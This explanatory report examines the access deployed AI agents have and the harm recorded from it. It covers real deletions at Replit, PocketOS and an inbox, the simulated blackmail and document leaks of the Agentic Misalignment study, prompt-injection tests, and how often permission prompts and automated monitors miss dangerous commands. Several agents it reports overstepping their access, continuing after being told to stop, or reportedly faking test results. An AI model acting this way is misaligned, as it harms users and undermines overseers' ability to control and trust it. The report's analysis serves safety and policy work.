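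Ordinary users also find it harder to supervise an agent while it works. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied first-time users, many of whom were unsure what the agents could do or what their own role should be while the agent was running. Programmers can at least read the list of commands afterwards, but consumers may not know whether an agent used a connector, a logged-in browser or another company's tool, and so may not know which permission to withdraw.

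Mistakes are also often harder to reverse than in programming, where version control can restore a deleted file. Nothing similar exists for a message sent to an employer or a non-refundable hotel booking. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, which should help with fraud. It is less clear who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing and the customer approves it, and Visa says liability standards are still far from consistent.

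The two groups also increasingly overlap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex use, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among people who aren't software developers. These newcomers have an agent that can run shell commands on their own computer, often without version control and with little idea what those commands do. The default sandbox limits what the agent can change outside its working folder, but a newcomer may struggle to judge a request to go beyond it.

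## Incidents and recorded damage

Agents have destroyed their users' data in ordinary use. The three best-documented cases, involving a company database, a personal inbox and a cloud account, happened between July 2025 and April 2026. The user had not asked for the deletion in any of them.

### A live database with no separate test copy

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than 100 hours building an app on Replit, a website where an agent writes and runs the software. Around 18 July, the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

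Lemkin hadn't knowingly given the agent access to live data. The agent had access because Replit apps were designed at the time to use a single database for both testing and live use. SaaStr writes that it never imagined this.

Only a written instruction protected the data. Lemkin had announced a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without permission, but Replit had no way to enforce one. He says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, though some of those warnings may not have concerned the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the remark just after describing another problem, in which the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

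The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's own introductory guide described rollbacks as covering databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

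Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and by developing a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation matters more because it removes the agent's access to live data whether or not the agent follows instructions.

### An instruction that the agent lost

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had spent weeks using the personal agent OpenClaw to sort a small test inbox. In February 2026 she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison quotes her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to."

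Yue says her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compress the conversation and lost her instruction. The agent then began moving old messages to the trash in bulk. A screenshot shows her objecting four times in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it. By the time she shut it down, it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

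Unlike Lemkin, Yue had granted the access herself and knew about it. She had no permission prompt, because her request to confirm first was only part of the conversation. Yan cites the case as evidence that such an instruction isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. A sandbox on the Mac mini would have helped little, because the emails were in an online account that the agent could use.

Yue could probably get most of the messages back. The commands in the screenshot moved Gmail messages to the trash, where they stay for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Published accounts don't include the number she restored.

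The cause is also not fully settled. Yue had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one. It's unclear why her later messages had no effect, since the agent received them after it had lost the original instruction.

### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. While working on another task, the agent found a Railway access token on Crane's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the volume's backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

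PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Crane, quoted by The Daily WTF, says nobody at the company knew the token could also delete live data. He says Railway had not warned them, and that they would never have stored the token if they had known. If a survey had asked Crane beforehand whether his agent could delete the company's database, he would presumably have said no.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says its system accepted the request as it would any other command with a valid token. Railway therefore had no check that could distinguish a mistaken deletion from an intended one. It isn't clear whether Crane had set Cursor to ask before running commands.

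The outage lasted 30 hours. According to the AI Incident Database, PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and started rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, which it expected to take weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data but later did, apparently in full. Railway's chief executive told Crane personally that the data had been recovered. The story was in the news by then, and a customer with less publicity might have waited longer.

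### Reports from later in 2026

Several more recent cases have less published detail, and most seem to rest on one person's account:

- In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news story.
- In September, a developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*.
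- In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.
- In November, a law professor asked a Claude agent to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

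If the developer's figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, so someone who interrupted it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700.

None of these cases involved a payment, so the evidence on agents that spend money remains thin. Mistaken purchases may not reach the press, because the user can often return the item.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 comes closest to measuring harm in ordinary use. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

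To count as serious, an action had to score at least 7 on the grading model's scale from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Sessions with manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

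These rates apply only to sessions that Anthropic flagged. Estimating a rate for all sessions would require multiplying each figure by the share of sessions flagged, then adding any harm in unflagged sessions. The 6.3% would represent 63 sessions in a million if Anthropic flagged one session in 1,000, or 630 if it flagged one in 100. Anthropic published neither the share it flagged nor the number of sessions it graded.

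Without the flagging rates, even the direction of the difference is uncertain. If Anthropic's systems flagged sessions under automated review more than 2.6 times as often as other sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up a larger share of all sessions under automated review than of all other sessions. That could happen if, for example, a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged, because the flagged sessions under automated review would then include many in which the reviewer had prevented the harm. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag.

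Users chose their own modes, so the groups may also have been doing different work. Anthropic now advises people to check high-stakes production changes themselves. If users followed similar advice then, the most dangerous jobs would have stayed under manual approval, and mistakes in those jobs were more likely to score 7 or above. Session length could have the opposite effect, because automated review lets Claude work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to do something harmful in each session.

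The sample included only accounts that had opted in, which probably excluded many companies with valuable systems that could be damaged. Anthropic also doesn't report how often a person agreed with the model's scores.

Despite these problems, the comparison shows that serious harm nobody had asked for occurred in sessions where permission prompts were on. The sessions came from a company's records, so this evidence doesn't depend on people choosing to complain, as individual stories do. A person may not have approved each harmful action, though, because some may have run under a saved allow rule.

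### Three actions that automated review stopped

Anthropic also describes three incidents inside the company in which automated review blocked Claude:

- Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have cut off hundreds of the specialised chips that were training AI models.
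- A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In each case, Claude then found a safer way or checked with the user. Nobody lost anything, so most collections of incidents would omit these events. They show that agents at a leading AI company had access to confidential reports, training jobs and administrative rights, and used that access to attempt harmful actions. It isn't clear whether another safeguard would have stopped the actions if the reviewer had let them through. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the reviewer's success, and it doesn't list the harmful actions that the reviewer missed.

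### Collections of incidents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, first released in April 2026, examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 came from GitHub issues. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

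Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved writing to files (such as replacing their contents), 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Among reports with enough detail about recovery, the owner could recover easily in 31% and with substantial effort in 29%. In the remaining 40%, at least some of the harm was permanent.

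Permanent loss was therefore more common in these reports than the Replit and PocketOS cases suggest. Both companies had a hosting provider that could restore the data, while someone whose agent deletes personal files may have no backup. However, nearly a quarter of the 207 reports were demonstrations by people looking for flaws, so the percentages include more than the damage users suffered.

The researchers also labelled the causes across all 290 reports. Many reports had more than one:

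| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 | Asked to delete only the files it had created, an agent deleted all the project's code |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | An agent lost the instruction when a long session was compressed |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led an agent to leak secrets |
| The product's safeguards failed | 147 | A sandbox left the project's own files unprotected |
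| The user had approved actions in advance | 80 | A user had switched off all prompts |

An AI agent produced the initial labels for most of the reports, and the researchers reviewed them.

Users had approved actions in advance in 28% of the reports, but that doesn't show whether advance approval makes harm more likely. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the same kinds of users approve actions in advance when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic found that a similar share of Claude Code sessions, 25%, started in bypass mode, but that figure covers one product and was published months after the last of these reports.

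Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, including one for controlling agents, so it benefits if such cases seem common. Some of these cases may also be among the 158 incidents in the academic study, so adding the two totals could count some cases twice. Because Cyera left out attacks, its collection can't be used to estimate how often outsiders cause the damage.

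### Why nobody can calculate a rate

One case proves that an agent's access led to a loss, but even a thousand cases wouldn't show how often this happens without a count of the sessions without a loss.

The 158 confirmed incidents amount to about six a month, across 13 products with millions of users between them. Most people who lose a few files probably don't publish a report, and nobody knows what share of incidents is published. If it were one in 100, the true total would be about 16,000, and if it were one in 10,000, about 1.6 million.

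The reports can't be used to rank products either. Claude Code accounted for 97 of the 290 and Codex for 61, but Claude Code could have more users, or its users could be more likely to post about problems.

Some incidents also get more publicity than others. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March. Her job at Meta was a large part of the appeal. The damage was exaggerated as the story spread. A speaker quoted by Ahmed said the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", though other accounts say it deleted hundreds of emails. Companies, by contrast, have good reasons to keep quiet about an agent that damaged their customers' data.

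Other sources report how common irreversible or out-of-scope actions are, but not how often they caused harm. Anthropic labeled 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, but most of those were presumably harmless. In EMA's survey, 65% of enterprises reported agents acting out of scope, though many of them may have lost nothing.

### Mistakes, manipulation and misaligned aims

An agent may delete a database because it confuses two systems, loses or misunderstands an instruction, is manipulated by an outsider, or pursues an aim its user doesn't share. Only the last of these is misalignment in the sense that worries most AI safety researchers.

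Most of the recorded cases look like mistakes or failures to follow instructions. Of the 168 reports in which the model's behaviour was a cause, 130 involved a wrong action and 21 involved prompt injection. The academic study classified 76 of the wrong actions as "wrong goal", meaning that the agent did a different task from the one requested, such as deleting files when the user had asked it to rename them, not that it had a lasting goal of its own.

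Yue's agent is much more likely to have lost an instruction than to have pursued a hidden aim. It had behaved well on her test inbox for weeks, and the trouble began when a much larger inbox forced it to compress the conversation. The PocketOS case is harder to interpret. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, which would be alarming in an employee, but it may have treated any credential it found as available for use.

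The Replit case contains the behaviour most suggestive of misalignment. Lemkin accused the agent of lying when it told him that he couldn't restore the deleted database. But the agent had openly admitted deleting it, and this claim made the deletion look worse, so the agent probably wasn't trying to hide the mistake. Lemkin also said that it had covered up bugs with fake data and false test results. That is closer to misalignment, because the agent would be making the software appear to work instead of making it work. The academic study likewise includes agents that changed a test so that their code would pass. But the public evidence on Replit consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, which can't establish why the agent acted as it did.

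Agents' own explanations don't establish what caused an incident. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the law professor's agent blamed its own carelessness. Models write these explanations afterward, in response to an angry user, and they may have little to do with the actual cause. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) presents the inbox case as an agent ignoring commands, but according to Yue, the agent no longer had the original command. Someone counting causes from such summaries could easily record a memory failure as defiance.

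These records contain few clear cases of misalignment, but this is only weak evidence that misalignment is rare, because harm that an agent deliberately caused and concealed well would go unreported. In 83% of the academic study's reports that covered when users noticed the harm, they noticed it immediately, as with missing files. In another 8%, mostly silent leaks of credentials, the affected user never found out, and the case is known only because security researchers reported it.

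## From laboratory misbehaviour to deployed access

Most of the evidence that AI models might harm people deliberately comes from simulations. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025, which placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned from company email that an executive was having an affair and that the company would shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, according to VentureBeat.

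Those rates measure how likely a model is to attempt something harmful in an artificial setting, which is the first factor in the harm chain. They can't measure how likely an agent is to have the access it would need, because the researchers supplied that access. But the scenarios show what access each harmful act needed, and this can be compared with the access people now give their agents.

### What the simulated agents could reach

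| Access in the simulations | How closely deployed agents match it |
|---|---|
| Reading a company mailbox | Closely |
| Private information that could damage someone | Closely |
| Sending email without approval | Closely, in some modes |
| No person or second model checking | Partly |
| Secret documents and a way to send them out | Closely, for some coding agents |
| Control over an emergency alert | No good evidence of a match |

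Reading email is an ordinary permission. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude's Gmail connector allows it by default without a permission prompt. Many mailboxes contain confidential information. Company agents may also see personnel records, a problem that *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes in agents that employees built themselves.

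Products have changed more in how they handle sending email. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, told VentureBeat in 2025 that permission barriers largely prevented real systems from doing what the simulated ones did. Claude can now send, reply to and forward Gmail messages. TechRadar reported at launch that Claude would ask for approval by default, and according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, it still does outside Auto mode. In Auto mode, Claude can send an email without asking unless an automated check flags it or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

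Anthropic planned to make Auto mode the default in most Claude apps from late October 2026, so many subscribers who connect Gmail probably now start with an agent that can send email without their approval.

If an agent's target were the person reading its replies, it could make a threat in the conversation without sending anything, using only its access to the mailbox. It would need a way to contact other people only to carry out the threat.

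Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the study, told VentureBeat that the simulations left out monitoring by a person or a second model, and that such safeguards are well placed to prevent these harms. Automated review, one such safeguard, would probably recognise an open threat to reveal an affair. But in one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 instead emailed Johnson's wife, posing as an automated security system and falsely claiming that company policy required it to notify her. A reviewer seeing only that message might take it for a routine notice. Anthropic's published figures on automated review come from Claude Code, so they don't measure how well it checks email.

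In another scenario, the model was deployed at a military contractor and had access to defence blueprints. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. Few users' agents have access to defence secrets, but a coding agent often has a company's private code and a network connection it could use to send that code out. Anthropic designed automated review never to approve sending code or secrets anywhere external. To do so, a user must leave the mode or run the command personally.

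The most extreme laboratory scenario, in which most models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die, has no clear counterpart in ordinary use. The researchers called the set-up "extremely contrived" and didn't think anyone would give current models such control (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In the API sample that Anthropic published in February 2026, the closest group of actions involved responding to fire emergencies and giving fire safety information, and some or all of these may also have been simulated.

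### What the critics' objections mean for access

Nolan also quotes the researchers' main caveat, that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real deployments usually offer alternatives. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute go further, arguing that the blackmail result shows what models can do but reveals little about how often they would do it in a less contrived setting. They point out that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to meet its goal.

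Most of this criticism concerns whether a model would attempt blackmail, whereas the question about access assumes that it would. The criticism is still relevant to access because the researchers restricted the model's options when they gave it a mailbox. A deployed agent with the same mailbox might be able to raise an objection with another manager or ask its user what to do. Wider access could therefore make an agent less likely to attempt harm, but increase the damage it could do if it tried.

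Summerfield and colleagues also discuss an earlier story in which the model lacked the access it needed. OpenAI had described GPT-4 trying to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, and deceiving the worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because GPT-4 couldn't browse the web. The researcher's help was a good reason to discount the story in 2023, but that objection is much weaker for an agent with its own browser or command line.

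The study also tested a written instruction as a safeguard. The researchers told models not to use personal affairs as leverage, among other things, and blackmail fell from 96% to 37%. Like Lemkin's code freeze on Replit, however, the instruction did not change what the models could access.

### How often nothing stops a dangerous command

Suppose a coding agent attempts a dangerous command and has the access to run it. The chance that nothing stops it depends on how many sessions run without prompts, and on how often the reviewer misses the danger in the others:

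P(not stopped) = u + (1 − u) × m

In this formula, u is the share of sessions without prompts and m is the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer misses. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode and that its paid testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. At those rates, about 90% of dangerous commands would get through (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864 = 0.898). If people refused 60%, as Yan's participants did when they approved actions one by one, 55% would get through (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55). If automated review covered every session and missed commands at the rate Anthropic measured, 11% would get through.

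| Sessions without prompts | Reviewer in the other sessions | Dangerous commands not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | People who refuse 13.6% | 90% |
| None | People who refuse 13.6% | 86% |
| 25% | People who refuse 60% | 55% |
| None | People who refuse 60% | 40% |
| 25% | Automated review that blocks 89% | 33% |
| None | Automated review that blocks 89% | 11% |

Bypass mode makes little difference when people reviewing commands miss most of the dangerous ones anyway. Abolishing it would lower the share of dangerous commands that get through only from 90% to 86%. It matters far more when automated review covers all other sessions, because bypass sessions then account for three quarters of the dangerous commands that get through. Users who had made bypass mode their default could keep it when Anthropic changed the standard setting, so the share that currently gets through in Claude Code may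 be closer to 33% than to 11%.

All these results depend on assumptions:

- Dangerous commands are equally likely in every kind of session. If people save bypass mode for harmless jobs, the true figures are lower. If they use it for long jobs on which agents go wrong more often, the figures are higher.
- In the calculations with human reviewers, people review every session outside bypass mode. Some users had already switched to automated review, which makes the 90% too high.
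- Every dangerous command in those sessions reaches a reviewer. Allow rules break this assumption when people review. If a rule already covered the command in 24% or 48% of those sessions, matching the two readings of Anthropic's figures on broad rules, the 55% would rise to 66% or 77%.
- No sandbox or forbidding rule applies. If half of the bypass sessions ran on isolated machines with nothing to lose, the 90% would fall to 77%.
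- The test commands resemble real ones, and the participants resemble real users. Reviewers may miss more when the danger is less obvious.
- A single command does the damage, and the agent tries only once.

If the last assumption is wrong, the true figure could be higher or lower. If the damage required three separately approved commands and the testers' mistakes were independent, about 64% of attempts would get past them, compared with 86% for one command. But an agent that looks for another way after a refusal gets more chances. Claude Code returns to manual approval by a person once automated review has blocked three actions in a row. If an agent had an independent 11% chance of succeeding on each of three attempts, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that recognises a danger once will usually recognise it again.

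The 11% figure also depends on the test. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic reports that its reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Anthropic had earlier reported a 17% miss rate for overreach in real use.

### Why averages can mislead

About 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in Anthropic's API sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and the sample covers only part of one company's traffic. Even a small share of mistakes among the irreversible calls would matter, because nobody could undo them.

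At least 27% of all the calls in the sample showed no sign of human involvement. If the same share held for the 8,000 irreversible calls, about 2,200 of them ran without a person involved. But the overall rates of irreversible calls and of calls without human involvement are compatible with any number from zero to 8,000. The number would be near zero if customers had people check exactly the steps that they couldn't reverse, and it could be close to 8,000 if most irreversible calls came from fully automated jobs, such as sending routine emails.

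Anthropic averaged risk and autonomy scores for groups of similar calls. The area of its chart where both were high was "sparsely populated but not empty". One group there involved backdoors for stealing API keys, disguised as ordinary software features (6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy). These may well have been security tests. A more ordinary group, deploying fixes to live web applications, scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

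The chart is evidence against the worst case, in which the riskiest actions are routinely the least supervised. However, a group's average can hide a few very risky calls. If 95% of the calls in a group scored 2 for risk and 5% scored 10, the group would average only 2.4. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual agent at a single bank or hospital wouldn't appear. The scores also cover only the actions agents took, not everything their access allowed.

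Other evidence on whether risk and supervision go together is mixed. People were less often involved in complex tasks than in simple ones, but complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous. Writing a compiler, for example, rarely causes harm. People and companies seem to add supervision where the danger is obvious, as Gusto's engineer does for production infrastructure and OpenAI does for payments. They seem to reduce it on long coding jobs, where an agent may find a dangerous credential that nobody knew was there.

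### The argument that little would stop a harmful attempt

One argument that laboratory misbehaviour could cause real damage is that much of the access agents had in the simulations is now routine. A coding agent without a sandbox can usually reach whatever its user's account can reach. Many users have saved rules that let an agent run almost any program without an approval prompt, and most testers approved a dangerous command when they saw one. In the EMA survey that Mascellino reports, most enterprises said that agents exceed their limits outside the laboratory too.

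Agents have also caused real harm by mistake. When an agent asked to delete PocketOS's database, Railway's system accepted the request because the agent's token was valid. It would have accepted the same request from an agent that meant harm. Stein discusses simulated blackmail and real deletions together because in both, the agent had tools that let it do something irreversible.

A sceptic can reply that incidents can't show that such access is common, because every incident involves an agent that had it. Deliberate harm may also need more specific access than a mistake does. An agent can accidentally delete almost any folder, but blackmail requires a secret and a way to contact the victim.

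This reply is right about the incidents, but it doesn't apply to the evidence from settings files, default settings and experiments, which doesn't depend on anything having gone wrong. A misaligned agent may need more specific access, but it could also search for what it needs, and it might be harder to stop. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect OpenAI's automated reviewer to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

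### The argument that existing safeguards are enough

The opposing argument is that agents have a lot of access but little harm follows from it. The worst figures on human approval come from paid testers with nothing at stake, and Claude Code no longer relies on such approval by default. Claude labelled 80% of the calls in Anthropic's API sample as coming from agents with at least one safeguard. In 2025, researchers from the blackmail study told VentureBeat that they hadn't observed this kind of misbehaviour in real deployments.

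The best experimental support comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack agents with prompt injections. It tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. Successful attacks would have led to harm such as fraud or stolen data. The models had broad access, and no person approved their actions. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with automated review on, and only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode without additional safeguards.

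However, the result depended heavily on the model. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automated review. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and the test left out the safeguards built into both companies' own browser extensions, so the gap may differ in ordinary use. People who grant an agent full access are relying on the model to behave well. The low success rate against Claude in bypass mode is evidence that Claude models seldom attempt the harmful act, but it doesn't show that anything would stop them if they did.

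The 80% figure has a similar problem. It counts safeguards that appear to exist, whether or not they work, so an approval prompt that someone accepts without reading counts as much as a sandbox.

The two sides also differ on what the lack of recorded deliberate harm shows. Such harm could be rare because models seldom attempt it, because they lack the access, or because something usually stops them, and the number of recorded cases isn't enough to tell which. For coding agents under manual approval, the direct evidence suggests that neither limited access nor human review was much of a barrier, so the rarity of deliberate harm probably had more to do with how seldom models attempted it. Automated review is much better at stopping obvious dangers, but it remains largely untested against models that try to deceive it.

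### How to word a claim for policymakers

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025), a commentary first published on the legal site Lawfare, makes clear that the blackmail happened in simulations. But it also describes the study as a test of models' propensity to carry out malicious plans, and Summerfield and colleagues argue that the study reveals little about propensity. A safer summary for policymakers is that models from several leading developers chose blackmail in a simulation that gave them few alternatives and included no monitoring. Whether a deployed agent could do the same is a separate question, and the evidence on it differs by type of agent.

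The claim about coding agents can be fairly strong: "Many coding agents can delete files or send out data using their user's access. In the largest experiment on permission prompts, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands and is now the default in Claude Code." The claim should name the product and the date, because a change of default can outdate the figures within weeks. It shouldn't say that 90% of harmful actions succeed, because that number describes what might happen after an agent has attempted something dangerous, and only under the calculation's assumptions.

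A claim about company agents has to rely more on surveys: "Many companies report giving agents broad access to important systems, but nobody has measured how often those agents can do serious damage without a person or safeguard stopping them." Survey results are easy to overstate. The 70% figure in Zorz's article only measures a change from the year before, but Help Net Security summarised the article as showing that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. Policymakers could also hear that the blackmail study's researchers recommended giving agents only the information they need and requiring human oversight of irreversible actions.

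A briefing on consumer agents should discuss email and money separately: "Some consumer agents can read a person's email and send messages without asking each time. There is little evidence that agents often spend people's money without approval." The second sentence describes current products and may become outdated, because OpenAI expects to loosen the approval step in ChatGPT Wallet. The briefing should therefore say which actions need approval by default, since many people will never change the setting.
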